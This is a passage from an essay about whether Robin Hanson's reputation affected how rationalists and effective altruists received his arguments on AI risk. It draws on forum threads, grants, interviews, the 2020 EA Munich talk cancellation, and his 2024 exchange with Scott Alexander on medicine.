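People discussed his manner more directly in a LessWrong thread under a post that attacked him for his treatment of "the doomers". One commenter said that he and LessWrong readers were talking past each other, and that he had a lot to contribute but perhaps communicated in a way that was "offputting to people here". Someone also complained that the post was as uncharitable to Hanson as he was to the doomers, and that LessWrong should respect what was good in his work and not dismiss it "on the vibes level". Of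 the comments discussed here, this comes closest to openly accusing people of discounting him, but it came from a bystander who could see that people were dismissive and could only guess why.

A commenter in the same thread complained that another recent post repeated points Hanson had been making for decades without citing him, which the commenter found "quite bizarre". If that was right, people were using Hanson's ideas without naming him, as one would expect if his name were a liability. A reply disputed the comparison. The post imagined a future in which biological humans, perhaps with machine parts, stay in control, whereas digital minds dominate the future Hanson describes. A writer who wanted the first future might have left Hanson out because he disagreed with him or had never read him on the subject.

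The critic who wrote the post responded to the charge of unfairness by saying that Hanson had "certainly earned being ruled in as a thinker many times over", meaning that he was worth reading for his good ideas however many bad ones he had. But the critic said that readers still have to notice when Hanson isn't making sense, and asked for specific places where the post had misunderstood him.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* ends in a similar way. The critic writes that Hanson's insights "blow me away constantly", with "one weird exception" when he explains why AI risk isn't so bad. A general discount for contrarians should have made this critic doubt Hanson on his other strange subjects too, and it evidently hadn't. Caplan had described disbelieving Hanson first and then thinking for years, whereas this critic was easily convinced on most subjects and resisted only where the critic already had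 a strong view. This recalls the people who gave a stranger little credit for judgements they had disagreed with.

### What the reasons leave out

The table below lists replies that addressed a specific statement Hanson made about AI and gave a reason. All appeared in 2023 or later, except possibly those in one undated thread. They come from rationalist and effective altruist sites and from Hanson's own blog. Each thread has one row, which gives the objection that took up most of the discussion. Where commenters disagreed, the choice of objection is a matter of judgement.

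| Reply | Date | Main reason | Persona mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong thread on the March restatement | 2023 | Premise judged false: history is a poor guide | Hardly |
| Readers' comments on Overcoming Bias | 2023 | Literature not addressed | Favourably: "a pretty smart guy" |
| *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* | 2023 | Premise judged false: the trend need not hold | Favourably |
| LessWrong thread on the Quillette essay | 2023 | Premise judged false: nobody can choose an AI's values | As well informed, and so unfair |
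| Effective Altruism Forum thread on the same essay | 2023 | Premise judged false: AIs may be neither tools nor persons | No |
| LessWrong post on "the doomers" and its thread | 2023 | Manner, in the comments | Yes, for and against him |
| Carlsmith | January 2024 | Premise under-argued, and motives wrongly imputed to opponents | No |
| *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence* | Undated | Premise judged false: descendants seldom exterminate ancestors | Yes: "a very Robin Hanson take" |

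Most of these people rejected a premise of his arguments, and they usually said which one. None of them cited his posts about sex or argued that he must be wrong because he is so often contrarian. This is what one would expect if critics judged his arguments mistaken. The complaints about neglected literature give some support to the explanation that he had fallen behind. At least one reader counted his reputation in his favor. The person on Overcoming Bias who called him smart said that his lack of worry was itself a reason to worry somewhat less. A small adjustment like that is a fair response to a contrarian's opinion when he gives no argument for it.

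Published criticism may not show how much Hanson's reputation affected the reception of his arguments, because people who dismiss a speaker seldom write a reply. Suppose a thousand people see a link to one of his essays. Five hundred skip it because of what they have heard about him, 480 read it without responding, and 20 write replies objecting to its premises. Every published reason would then concern the argument, even though his reputation had kept half the potential readers away. These numbers are invented, and no one has counted the real ones. A critic who writes a rebuttal of several thousand words has given Hanson's argument attention that a reader who discounted his views would most likely have withheld.

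The few critics who did write about Hanson's argument also had reason not to mention his reputation. On LessWrong, admitting that they had discounted the argument because it was his would have meant admitting a mistake in public. A critic might also find a flaw sooner because he expected one, and then honestly report only the flaw. That would be hard to detect from the reply, since the flaw could be real. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* came from a critic who rarely saw anyone else defend optimism with Hanson's kind of argument, so there had been few chances to see whether this critic would have received the same reasoning better under another name.

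## Citations, interviews, posts and grants

People could ignore Hanson because of his reputation without saying so, but if enough of them did, he should have received fewer citations, invitations, grants and replies. Most of these have dates, and grants also have amounts.

### What his citations measure

Hanson's George Mason University page lists 6,958 citations and over ninety academic publications. The citation total is a poor guide to his influence on AI because it combines citations of his work on foom with citations of his work on unrelated subjects, such as prediction markets. His papers have appeared in journals as different as *Public Choice*, *Medical Hypotheses* and the *Astrophysical Journal*. Much of his writing about AI is also in blog posts, which academics seldom cite.

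Even a citation count limited to AI would mix different kinds of use. In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in each past era. But when Hanson read the book in 2014, he complained that it barely discussed his main objection to foom. A citation count would include Bostrom's use of Hanson's economic history but would not show whether the book answered his criticism.

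The other totals on the page have the same problem. Hanson has given 400 invited talks and has 1,100 media mentions. Videos featuring his ideas have drawn as many as 7.9 million views each, but most of the videos are about the "Great Filter", his term for whatever stops dead matter from developing into a civilization that spreads through space.

### Interviews and money before 2018

Organizations close to the rationalists left better evidence. The EA Forum entry on Hanson lists a November 2013 interview on "serious futurism" by Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's own organization. The institute also published the 2008 debate as a book, which it would hardly have done if it wanted readers to forget Hanson's side of the argument.

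His post at the Future of Humanity Institute is weaker evidence, since a research associate does not have to work on AI. But he held the title by January 2014 and kept it until the institute closed in 2024, so he did not lose it over the 2018 scandal.

In January 2014 the charity evaluator GiveWell talked to Hanson about conditional prediction markets, which forecast what would happen if someone made a particular decision (GiveWell, *Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University*, 2014). He discussed AI on April 20, 2016, with the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker run by GiveWell and the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University* (2016) describes the conversation as part of an investigation into the risks of advanced AI. The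 staff wanted to know why he doubted a "hard takeoff", which is close to what he and Yudkowsky called foom. They discussed how complex the human brain is, how complex systems usually improve, and how much advantage a new innovation tends to give its owner.

Two months later Open Philanthropy recommended paying Hanson $264,525 over three years to develop his alternative. An extra $12,910 in 2017, to cover the rising cost of replacing him in the classroom, brought the total to $277,435. The project budget, George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, allocates about 87 percent of the original sum to salaries and benefits. Hanson was to assume that human-level AI would come from the steady accumulation of ordinary software, with no single company or state in control, and to work out the social consequences, ideally in a book.

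Open Philanthropy explained its decision to fund Hanson's project in *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016). Its staff did not think his scenario was necessarily the most likely one, and they disagreed with some of *The Age of Em*. But they considered him knowledgeable about economics, AI and futurism, and "a particularly original thinker". They expected the project to produce useful data and a model that people studying other scenarios could copy. They also believed that he would turn to other research without the grant, and that nobody else planned to fund the project.

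The staff clearly respected Hanson without adopting his conclusions, and the grant page explains their doubts. Their main worry was that advanced AI might turn out to be very different from other software, and that they would later decide they could have foreseen this. The worry was sensible, because today's leading systems acquire most of their abilities by training on data, whereas Hanson had imagined a long accumulation of separate programs. The other part of his scenario, in which no single developer dominates, has held up better so far. Hanson reviewed the page before publication, so it was unlikely to criticize him personally. Still, an organization that thought his reputation made his work on AI worthless would not have spent over a quarter of a million dollars on it. His posts about rape were six or seven years old by then and had not prevented the grant.

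In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson told his readers that he had never before had support for his futurist work, even during the years he spent writing *The Age of Em*. He planned to use what software engineers know to describe in economic terms what goes into making software, what comes out and how people use it. He could then put that description into standard economic models to see what happens as the software sector slowly takes over the economy. He also challenged readers who thought the software that will eventually do nearly all jobs would differ in foreseeable ways from the software of the last seventy years. He asked them to explain the difference in terms an engineer or economist would understand, and said he would try to fit the most common answers into his analysis. One reader replied that deep learning, the method behind most recent progress, was not fundamentally different from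 existing practice.

Hanson's university page lists two books, and neither is the one Open Philanthropy hoped for. By September 2019, a few months after its three-year grant was due to end, he was telling interviewers that a study of automation in American jobs had occupied him "for the last few years".

### The AI Impacts interview

Those interviewers, Bergal and Long, spoke to Hanson for AI Impacts on September 5, 2019. The interview was one of five with people who were relatively optimistic about AI, and it shows how much of his case people inside the field had the chance to hear. He gave his arguments about lumpiness and about waiting for concrete problems, and explained why he distrusted other people's forecasts.

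AI researchers tend to say machines will match humans in 40 or 50 years. But in one survey, researchers asked when most people will lose their jobs gave dates about twice as far off. If machines can do everything more cheaply, the two dates should be close together. Hanson thinks people are overconfident about distant, abstract things and more realistic about particular ones, so he would ask researchers how far their own speciality has come toward matching humans in the past twenty years. As a made-up example, if they said a tenth of the way, the rest would take another 180 years at that pace.

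He also argued that intelligence has no simple core to discover. He compared the brain to a program of 100,000 lines that spends 90 percent of its time running 100 of them. Brains do many things at once, so the part corresponding to those 100 lines would fill 90 percent of the brain's volume. A scientist who understood that part could explain most of the tissue and still not know how the brain works, because the rarely used parts are also necessary. For the same reason, a machine that performed a bee's dance wouldn't impress him much. He wanted an artificial insect that could survive in a complicated world with predators and parasites.

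Hanson also credited culture with humans' sudden lead over other apes, a precedent that people who expect foom often cite. He said that human brains have much the same architecture as chimpanzee brains, with modest improvements in watching, imitating and making precise sounds that were enough to let culture accumulate. (This doesn't entirely remove the worry, since small improvements that cross a threshold can still have enormous effects.)

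Hanson told the interviewers he would change his mind if better architectures turned out to improve AI systems enormously. As an AI researcher, he had noticed that people credited a system's success to its architecture, when most good systems were good because someone had put in a lot of work. He suggested building systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort, and measuring how much each matters. An architecture that makes a system 10 percent better is worth having but won't put one team far ahead of the rest, while one that makes it a hundred times better would make a sudden leap believable.

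Hanson's automation study used ratings of about 800 kinds of American jobs over twenty years. About 25 mundane facts about a job predicted half of the variation in how automated it was, and this hardly changed over that time. Becoming more automated had almost no effect on a job's wages or number of workers. He conceded that such data measure the effects AI is already having, not the extreme possibilities that most of his opponents fear.

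Hanson thought a hundred people, perhaps even ten, would be enough to think about AI risk in the abstract. He proposed a book with twenty chapters on twenty scenarios, only one of them about AI, to turn other people's attention to different futures.

Near the end he complained that he got "very little engagement". By his account, Yudkowsky and others stopped debating critics once they had funding and recognition. He said they would rush to explain the complications to a high-status person who made a careless remark about AI on a conference panel, but left their most thoughtful, long-standing critics waiting. So almost three years before the 2022 post, Hanson already had a theory that people ignored him because of status. Low status isn't the same as a contrarian reputation, although the reputation could have lowered his status. The theory also fits this series badly, because the interviewers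 gave him the same platform as a PhD student.

### How people answered the interview

Bergal (2019) introduced the conversation that November in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI*. She noted that Hanson expected human-level AI to take a century or more, much longer than the 50 years researchers gave, and she thought this explained a lot of his disagreement with people who worry about AI. She called him a "longtime thinker on the future of AI" and did not mention his reputation.

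The fullest answer appeared on LessWrong within two weeks. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, which began as a comment there that got too long, highly recommended the interview but disagreed "with almost all of it" and gave reasons.

Hanson's twenty-chapter book puzzled the writer, who could think of only two broad kinds of future, one in which technology stops advancing forever and one in which machines with general intelligence become central to everything people do. The writer thought that even if brain emulations came first, they would go on to invent such machines, so most of the nineteen other chapters would also be about AI.

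On waiting, the writer agreed that there would be more to do later but listed questions people could already work on, such as how to specify an AI that follows norms and what goals it should have. Decisions taken now also matter, because if researchers can show that one way of building AI is dangerous while it is still decades from working, they can fairly easily persuade people to try another. Once anyone can download working code for free, persuading people to switch is nearly hopeless. Hanson's comparison with the year 1000 doesn't address this, because nobody then was choosing between designs for a nuclear weapon.

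The writer also showed how gradual progress could end in disaster. In that scenario, each year's systems cause worse accidents, people try fixes that fail or make the systems less useful, and some countries regulate while others keep building. If building the systems takes *N* years and learning to make them safe takes *N* + 5, five years of warning aren't enough. Hanson expects people to fix problems as they appear, and he said little in the interview about problems people see clearly but can't fix.

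The writer's neatest objection is to Hanson's citation data. Citations in mathematics, as in other fields, are spread over many papers, yet the Poincaré conjecture went unproved for about a century until Grigori Perelman, a recluse, announced a proof in 2002. Almost nobody could have said a year earlier how close it was. The Wright brothers surprised people in much the same way. So the even spread of citations, which Hanson had offered as his most concrete measure of lumpiness, is compatible with sudden private breakthroughs. The objection doesn't affect his records of locomotives and computers, but it is still an open question whether human-level AI will arrive gradually, as faster locomotives did, or all at once, like a finished proof.

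A reader added that there was already a book with about twenty chapters on different catastrophes, one of them about AI. This was *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom co-edited in 2008. Another reader later pointed out that *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book about threats to humanity's future, gave AI only about a quarter of one chapter. That reader suggested that part of the community might be moving towards the balance Hanson wanted, but nobody claimed that he had caused any such shift.

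Hanson also answered questions himself, and the most revealing one was about what economists call agency problems, the losses people suffer when someone they hire, such as a manager or a lawyer, has interests of his own. Paul Christiano had described a future in which AI agents serve people badly. Hanson replied on his blog that the economic literature doesn't show these losses growing when the agent is smarter. Christiano answered that this wasn't his argument, which left Hanson "kind of baffled". So at least one leading researcher replied to Hanson that year.

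Readers took Hanson's claim seriously enough to ask for the models he had in mind, in which a limited person hires a far more capable agent. He took their request less seriously, sending a link to a Google Scholar search and, when pressed, a second search and three papers. The reader who had asked checked the papers and found that none fitted, because either the agent was the limited one or both sides were equally limited. Another reader had asked several economists, who couldn't suggest anything new either. Such models also usually let the employer refuse the deal, which caps the loss, whereas people who fear AI are thinking of an agent that can take what it wants. Hanson may have been right that the literature gives no cause for alarm, but that isn't reassuring if the literature doesn't cover the case.

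### The other optimists

The rest of the series allows a rough comparison. AI Impacts also interviewed Christiano, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and two younger researchers, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave. Like Hanson, they thought sudden jumps were unlikely and expected people to solve many problems as they arose. But Christiano thought AI might destroy about a tenth of the future's expected value, and Shah thought there was about a 50% chance of human-level AI within twenty years.

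Shah was then a PhD student at Berkeley and, according to *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal 2019), a prominent effective altruist. He gave AI a 90 percent chance of being safe without extra effort. His interview drew a longer discussion on LessWrong than Hanson's did, much of it about that number. One reader, who feared that people would copy one another's pessimism, asked for evidence that 90 percent was unusually high. Another asked whether the other 10 percent covered only human extinction or also a future in which people survive with corrupted values. Shah replied repeatedly, admitted that his terms were hard to define, and said that on another day he might have answered 80 or 95.

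Hanson and Shah both got probing questions, but Shah got more. He may have attracted more discussion because he was an established insider, and his detailed replies invited further questions, while Hanson's search links didn't. These factors could explain the difference, but the comparison is too loose to rule out Hanson's reputation as a cause.

Shah's opinion of Hanson's interview is better evidence. He agreed with almost all of it, although he noticed that it was more or less an argument against his own job. He disagreed about agency problems and timing. He thought Hanson's claim about agency problems was crazy if it meant that a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible would leave most things of value intact, and he had his own reasons to expect an earlier date. He judged Hanson's arguments individually rather than discounting them across the board.

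### Whether engagement had thinned by 2022

| Date | Event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Futurism |
| January 2014 | Conversation with GiveWell | Prediction markets |
| April 2016 | Conversation with Open Philanthropy | Doubts about hard takeoff |
| June 2016 | Grant from Open Philanthropy | AI as accumulated software |
| September 2019 | Interview by AI Impacts | AI risk |
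| November 2019 | Reply on LessWrong | AI risk |
| March and August 2020 | Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz, listed under LessWrong | Deliberate Covid infection; blackmail |
| June 2022 | Hanson complains that it seems years since anyone engaged him | AI risk |
| November 2022 | Future of Life Institute podcast | Forecasting AI |
| January to August 2023 | 22 podcasts, articles and conversations | AI risk |

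Hanson's complaint came two and a half years after the end of 2019, so he was about right when he wrote that it seemed "years". *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* lists 21 items under "On Aliens" from January 2021 to the day of the complaint. The earliest of its 23 items under "On AI Risk" dates from five months after the complaint. He may have filed older pieces about AI under other headings, and one of the 21 items under "On Aliens", a podcast from June 2021, has both UFOs and AI in its title.

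The timing of the gap doesn't fit the April 2018 scandal very well. AI Impacts interviewed Hanson seventeen months after it, and people in the field answered him at length. If his reputation drove them away, it took more than a year and a half. Hanson had also moved on to other subjects. He spent much of 2020 arguing that people should consider deliberate infection with small doses of Covid, and by April 2022 he was writing a book about aliens. Rationalists were still willing to debate him in 2020 on whatever he was working on.

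Some LessWrong readers hadn't noticed what Hanson had written about AI. His 2022 complaint was posted there twice by accident, and the duplicate, *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, described him as having been "quiet for a while" since the 2008 debate. In fact, he had written about foom in 2014 and 2017, and had given the interview less than three years earlier. The reader who posted the duplicate was interested enough to share the link and sounded pleased to hear from him again, so the more likely reason for the oversight is that posts on Hanson's own blog no longer reached everyone on LessWrong.

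Other people felt the same neglect. AI Impacts reported that its interviewees kept saying, unprompted, that there was too little argument about AI safety. Christiano and Hanson both mentioned unfinished debates, and Shah and Gleave said they understood other people's views less well than they would like. Christiano was at the centre of the field and had no scandals, so part of what Hanson took for neglect of himself was probably how the field treated everyone.

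Attention to Hanson's views on AI returned quickly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, released a podcast with him about AI on November 24, 2022, six days before ChatGPT. The other 22 items came in the following year, when his reputation was much the same but public interest in AI was far greater. Some of the new audience had never heard of him in connection with AI. Hanania was surprised in 2023 to learn that "AI doomerism" had smart critics, and ashamed to have found the 2008 debate so late.

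People argued with Hanson as well as inviting him to state his views. For *Robin Hanson AI x-risk debate highlights and analysis*, the host of the podcast *Doom Debates* debated him for two hours, then reviewed the recording and wrote up further arguments of his own. Most listeners thought the debate was good, but some complained that it was too much like an interview and that the host hadn't "nailed" Hanson.

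## The talk cancelled in Munich in 2020

In August 2020, the same month as one of his debates with Mowshowitz, an effective altruism group in Munich withdrew an invitation to Hanson because of his old posts. This is the clearest documented case in which he lost a platform in the community because of his reputation.

EA Munich (2020) published its own account. Its eight organisers, all volunteers, invited Hanson in mid-July to speak at their online August meetup, where they expected 25 to 30 people. He agreed to talk about reforming tort law, the law under which people sue for harm. On Tuesday, August 4, while advertising the event to other institutions, the organisers learned of his writing on rape and the "redistribution" of sex and of the criticism it had drawn, including the *Slate* profile. They asked the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which advises local groups, what to do. Six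 then voted to cancel, one voted against, and one was neutral.

The organisers' main reason against cancelling was that they didn't want to encourage "cancel culture" or leave room only for uncontroversial ideas. They gave three reasons for cancelling, but said they disagreed among themselves about how strong these were. First, the group regularly introduces newcomers to effective altruism, and newcomers might connect Hanson's statements with the whole movement. Second, the organisers doubted that they could moderate a heated discussion. Third, some of his statements troubled them, including a tweet about Juneteenth, the American holiday marking the end of slavery. They thought people often take his hypotheticals as recommendations, and that such statements might "rekindle misogynistic sentiments" even if he didn't intend it. They still believed he had raised "interesting and valuable ideas",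 and linked to a recording of a similar talk from October 2019.

The CEA employee who advised them had looked at that recording too. The adviser thought either cancelling or going ahead could be reasonable, but noted that Hanson suggests torture as a possible penalty and, judging from a quick look at the slides, doesn't answer objections to it. So the tort talk might have upset some newcomers by itself, though the organisers didn't give this as a reason.

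### What the organisers feared

Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, attended a debrief with the organisers and came away with a somewhat different impression. Nearly everyone who spoke there had wanted to hear Hanson and had only minor objections to his views. They were mostly afraid of how outsiders would react, and in particular that people would disrupt the talk.

This is hard to reconcile with the third reason in the published statement. The organisers had first worded that reason more strongly, but the CEA adviser suggested toning it down. Habryka opposed the cancellation, and organisers who had just been heavily criticised in public may have played down their dislike of Hanson's posts when they talked to him. But one organiser later quoted Habryka's summary and said it described the situation "pretty well". This organiser recalled that a possible partner had found the press coverage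 and told the group it couldn't work with them if they hosted Hanson. Only one of the group's last 15 speakers had been a woman, and the organiser worried that the coverage would make women feel less welcome. With so little time, cancelling seemed safer than working out how to reduce the risks.

The organisers also had the philosopher Peter Singer in mind. His arguments about giving helped to inspire effective altruism, but his views on disability draw protests in the German-speaking countries, where activists have tried to keep audiences out of his talks and someone once assaulted him. An organiser in the United States said that when a group there hosted him, a few people took over the questions at the end to ask about disabled people, and for two years afterwards others knew the group mainly as "the group that invited Peter Singer".

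Commenters argued about whether the Munich group had given in to blackmail. One distinguished threats from warnings, arguing that if an organisation truly does not want to work with a group that hosts Hanson, telling the group in advance is a courtesy, and it makes sense to look for a compromise. If the organisation would cut ties only to pressure the group, giving in invites more threats. Habryka put the chance that something close to blackmail had happened at 85 to 90 percent, although the organisers had told him that the one explicit threat, to end an affiliation with the group, played little part in their decision. CEA's adviser said the threat had not come from CEA. Whether the group received a threat or a warning matters much less to Hanson than to the group, because he loses the invitation in either case.

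### The argument over the decision

Aaron Gertler, who worked for CEA but was writing for himself, defended the group's right to decide in *Some thoughts on the EA Munich // Robin Hanson incident*. He called the *Slate* profile uncharitable and thought groups should generally choose speakers for their best ideas, not their most misguided ones. But he thought a small group has good reason not to host a speaker most of its members don't want. A local meetup that disinvites someone disappoints very few people, while a large university may disappoint thousands. He also found the people attacking the group online uncharitable.

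In the discussion that followed, Gertler imagined a German survivor of sexual abuse who looks Hanson up before the talk, finds the post about "gentle silent rape", and decides to have nothing more to do with effective altruism. Habryka answered that nobody can build an intellectually diverse community out of people who leave whenever it hosts someone who has offended them, even on another subject. He accepted that such people might be common and have a lot to offer, but thought accommodating them would drive out more people than it kept. Neither man had figures, and the answer probably differs between a public meetup for beginners and a forum for people who already know each other.

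Gertler also guessed that some of Hanson's writing had been, on the whole, "detrimental to his own influence", and that his best ideas would have had a better chance without it. This comes close to the claim that Hanson's reputation caused people to discount him. But Gertler wasn't writing about AI in particular, said he didn't know Hanson, and allowed that the controversies might have brought more people to Hanson's good ideas.

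A pseudonymous writer, Larks, made the fullest case against cancelling in *Avoiding Munich's Mistakes*, published on October 14. Larks argued that effective altruism depends on people who raise moral problems that sound strange or offensive at first. Many people were offended when its founders suggested that a banker who gives his salary away might do more good than a doctor. Larks counted Hanson's posts on sexual inequality as the same kind of exploration, and argued that effective altruists are free to ignore or reject such work but shouldn't treat someone worse for having done it.

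Larks also argued that criticism of a speaker counts only if it bears on the talk. If a group invites a sleep scientist and then learns that his book is full of errors, it should reconsider, because he might tell its members false things about sleep. The *Slate* profile gave no reason to think that Hanson was wrong about tort law. Larks's rule is a good one for deciding whom to believe, but the organisers didn't doubt Hanson's competence. They worried mainly about what newcomers would associate with the group, which an unfair article can affect as much as a fair one.

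Some of Larks's other points were stronger. The group had hosted a talk on psychedelic drugs the month before, so it was evidently not avoiding controversy in general. Backing down also encourages people to take offence by showing them that complaints work. Larks was less fair about the organisers' fears for women's rights, and mocked the idea that an online talk to 20 or 30 people could undo feminism. A commenter pointed out that the organisers were worried about Hanson's ideas becoming much more popular and didn't want to contribute to that. Another thought Larks was judging a German group by American examples.

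In a reply to Larks, CEA's adviser agreed with many of the concerns and regretted not discussing them with the organisers at the time. But the adviser thought pressing volunteers to hold events they don't want would make it harder to be an organiser.

Hanson complained on Twitter that the group hadn't adequately explained its decision, and the organisers then drafted their public statement. A commenter on the affair also quoted a tweet by Hanson about people who hear an offensive meaning in a remark even after the speaker has disowned it. Hanson wrote that they "CHOOSE to hear Y, knowing enough associates also choose that", and that other people can choose the opposite. The commenter objected that these listeners may simply be reasoning, because what someone says about the facts is often good evidence of his morals and politics. Both can be right about different listeners, but Hanson's remark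 fits the Munich organisers rather well if Habryka's account is accurate, because most of them seem to have cared less about their own reaction than about everyone else's.

### The cost of association

The Munich case shows how a speaker can lose invitations from people who respect him. Suppose a small group values a talk by Hanson at 10 and a talk by its second choice at 8. If inviting Hanson carries a 1 in 20 chance of a scandal that would cost the group 100, the expected cost is 5, and his talk is worth only 5 to the group. It invites the other speaker, although every member would rather hear Hanson. A bigger organisation that would lose only 20 in the same scandal has an expected cost of 1, so it invites him. (The numbers are invented.)

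If this is how hosts decide, Hanson's reputation should hurt him most with small groups that deal with the public, and least with secure institutions and podcasters whose audiences like an argument. The little evidence there is fits this. The Future of Humanity Institute kept him as a research associate until it closed, and the Future of Life Institute had him on its podcast in 2022.

The risk to the host is also much the same whatever Hanson talks about. The Munich newcomers would have found the same search results about him before a talk on AI as before one on tort law. His posts about sex could therefore have reduced the audience for his views on AI without making anyone think less of his arguments. Some hosts were also afraid to invite Singer, but effective altruists still accepted much of what he had said about charity.

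It is very hard to tell how often hosts avoid Hanson. The Munich group found the posts after it had invited him. One commenter noted that if it had found them earlier, it would presumably never have invited him, and nobody would have known. The organisers promised to check future speakers for controversies, which would let them reject a speaker privately instead of cancelling a talk publicly. So we can't infer from the scarcity of known cases that hosts rarely avoid him, or that they often do.

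Hosts can also face criticism for avoiding Hanson, at least once an invitation is public. The organisers wrote that they weren't used to the pressure they were now under, and a tort law talk to 30 people probably would not have caused as much trouble. One effective altruist said the decision made him less interested in working with others in the movement, and suggested that the group invite Hanson again. A commenter who defended the group's right to decide, but thought it had decided wrongly, said that very few people in the movement had supported the decision and that most other groups would probably not have made it. Such a reaction gives hosts a reason not to withdraw an invitation to Hanson, though little reason to invite him in the first place.

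Fear of being associated with Hanson would explain lost invitations better than it would explain the lack of replies he complained about in 2022. A host lends a speaker some of its reputation, but a critic who publishes a rebuttal doesn't vouch for him, so people who feared the association could still have safely written against him. The timing is also only weak evidence. The cancellation came during the gap in replies about AI after 2019, but so did his many interviews about aliens, and those show that plenty of hosts were not afraid of him.

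The group's decision had no visible connection to Hanson's views on AI. The organisers didn't mention them, and Larks cited Hanson's early writing on AI as one reason to value him.

### The dispute over Manifest

In June 2024 a larger host, the prediction-market conference Manifest, got the kind of publicity the Munich organisers had feared. *The Guardian* published an article about it under a headline about a group with "racist ties". Bentham's Bulldog (2024), a blogger who considered the article a smear, noted that it linked to a piece calling Hanson creepy. That piece was presumably the *Slate* profile, which was by then six years old and was about sex rather than race.

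One of the organisers responded in *Why so many racists at Manifest*, acknowledging that the conference had invited "a handful of controversial speakers" and listing all 57 people it had featured on its website. Hanson was third on the list. He had helped to invent the conference's subject, so leaving him out would have been odd. An organiser choosing speakers for a general event on AI might weigh the risk of inviting him differently. The dispute was about race, and Yudkowsky was on the list too, so Hanson's doubts about AI risk don't seem to have played any part in it.

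## The same man on other subjects, and the same views from other people

Two comparisons come close to a controlled test of whether Hanson's reputation led rationalists to discount his views on AI. If they distrusted him whatever he said, they should have resisted his ideas on other subjects about as much as his ideas on AI. If they objected to the man more than to the argument, they should have been more receptive to similar views from people with less contrarian reputations.

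### Medicine

In April 2024 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published a long attack on Hanson's claims about medicine. He wrote that he had put it off for fifteen years because he worried it would be "harsh and annoying" to use his platform to beat up on "one contrarian who nobody else listens to". He changed his mind when he learned that Caplan also took the argument seriously. Hanson quoted this explanation at the start of his reply, *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*.

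Alexander, among the most widely read writers in the community, admitted here that Hanson's standing had kept him from answering an argument he thought wrong. Hanson complained of much the same treatment on AI. Alexander's motive was closer to tact than to contempt, but Hanson still got no answer. The excuses for not answering Hanson on AI don't apply to medicine, where language models hadn't made his views outdated and he hadn't missed a decade of technical papers.

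Hanson relies on experiments that gave randomly chosen people cheaper medical care and then compared everyone's health. One, run by the RAND Corporation in the late 1970s, followed 7,700 Americans for three to five years. Those with cheaper care used 30 to 40 percent more of it and ended up no healthier. He draws the same conclusion from a 2008 Oregon lottery for free insurance and a hospital insurance trial among 52,300 people in the Indian state of Karnataka. He trusts these experiments more than the thousands of trials of single treatments because researchers can more easily hide a failed drug trial, or search its data until something looks significant, than do the same with a large experiment.

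Alexander thought the experiments were too weak to support Hanson's conclusion. Cheaper insurance improves someone's health only if he goes to the doctor, the doctor finds something and treats it, and the treatment works. Each step excludes some people. In Oregon, the share of people taking diabetes drugs was 5 percentage points higher in the insured group, and the drugs lower a standard measure of blood sugar by about one point. So the group's average should have fallen by about 0.05 of a point, but the experiment couldn't distinguish a change smaller than 0.1 from chance. It would have missed the effect even if the drugs worked as well as doctors believe. Alexander also noted that 20 percent of heart attack patients died within 30 days in 1995 and only 12.4 percent in 2015, although the later patients were older.

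Hanson replied that Alexander had misrepresented him. Hanson doubted only the value of the extra medicine that people in rich countries buy, such as what a person gets by spending $7,000 a year instead of $5,000. *The Elephant in the Brain* calls modern medicine "often very effective" and credits vaccines and emergency care with saving many lives. In 2007 he had proposed cutting medicine in half, and he said he would have proposed cutting all of it if he had thought it was all useless.

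Alexander, in *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, apologised but couldn't reconcile this with other things Hanson had written. On whether antibiotics had dramatically reduced deaths from key diseases, Hanson's answer had been "Well, not much actually." He had argued that doctors can't tell marginal care from the rest. Some health economists refused to cut anything until they knew which parts worked, and Hanson had compared them to a monkey that gets caught because it won't let go of a nut inside a gourd. Other readers had also taken him to mean that medicine is useless, and Alexander asked why he hadn't corrected them in fifteen years. He offered Hanson three positions to choose from:

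1. Nobody can tell good treatments from bad ones, but the average treatment is worth having, so people should keep them all.
2. Nobody can tell, and the average treatment isn't worth its cost, so people should doubt antibiotics and cancer care too.
3. People can tell, and they should drop the bad treatments, as most doctors already agree.

In *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine*, Hanson chose the third, although he thought doctors identify too little waste to cut medicine in half. He agreed that Alexander "isn't the only person to misunderstand me" and suggested that patients could spot care to skip by asking whether regions that spend little on medicine offer the treatment, whether the doctor recommends it strongly, and whether they would pay for it themselves. On May 10, in *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*, Alexander wrote that he basically agreed, called this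 "a pretty reasonable position" and apologised again. The two had come close to agreement in a little over two weeks, after fifteen years of silence.

They still disagreed about the insurance experiments, and the evidence Alexander published that day mostly went against Hanson. In one study, a quirk in the rules of Medicare, the American insurance programme for the old, suddenly raised what some patients paid for drugs. They bought fewer drugs and died more often. Those at highest risk cut back more than others on the drugs that would have helped them most, which counts against Hanson's advice to ask what one would pay for. Hanson had also doubted a study in which middle-aged Americans who received a letter about health insurance died slightly less often. His reason was that the result weakened when the researchers tried other age ranges. Jacob Goldin, one of the researchers, answered that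 it should weaken, because younger adults rarely die and the letters persuaded fewer of them to buy insurance.

Alexander had considered the milder interpretation and rejected it. Hanson's reputation may have made the misreading easier, since readers who expect outrageous claims from someone will accept an outrageous reading sooner. But Hanson himself had made the remarks about antibiotics and monkeys.

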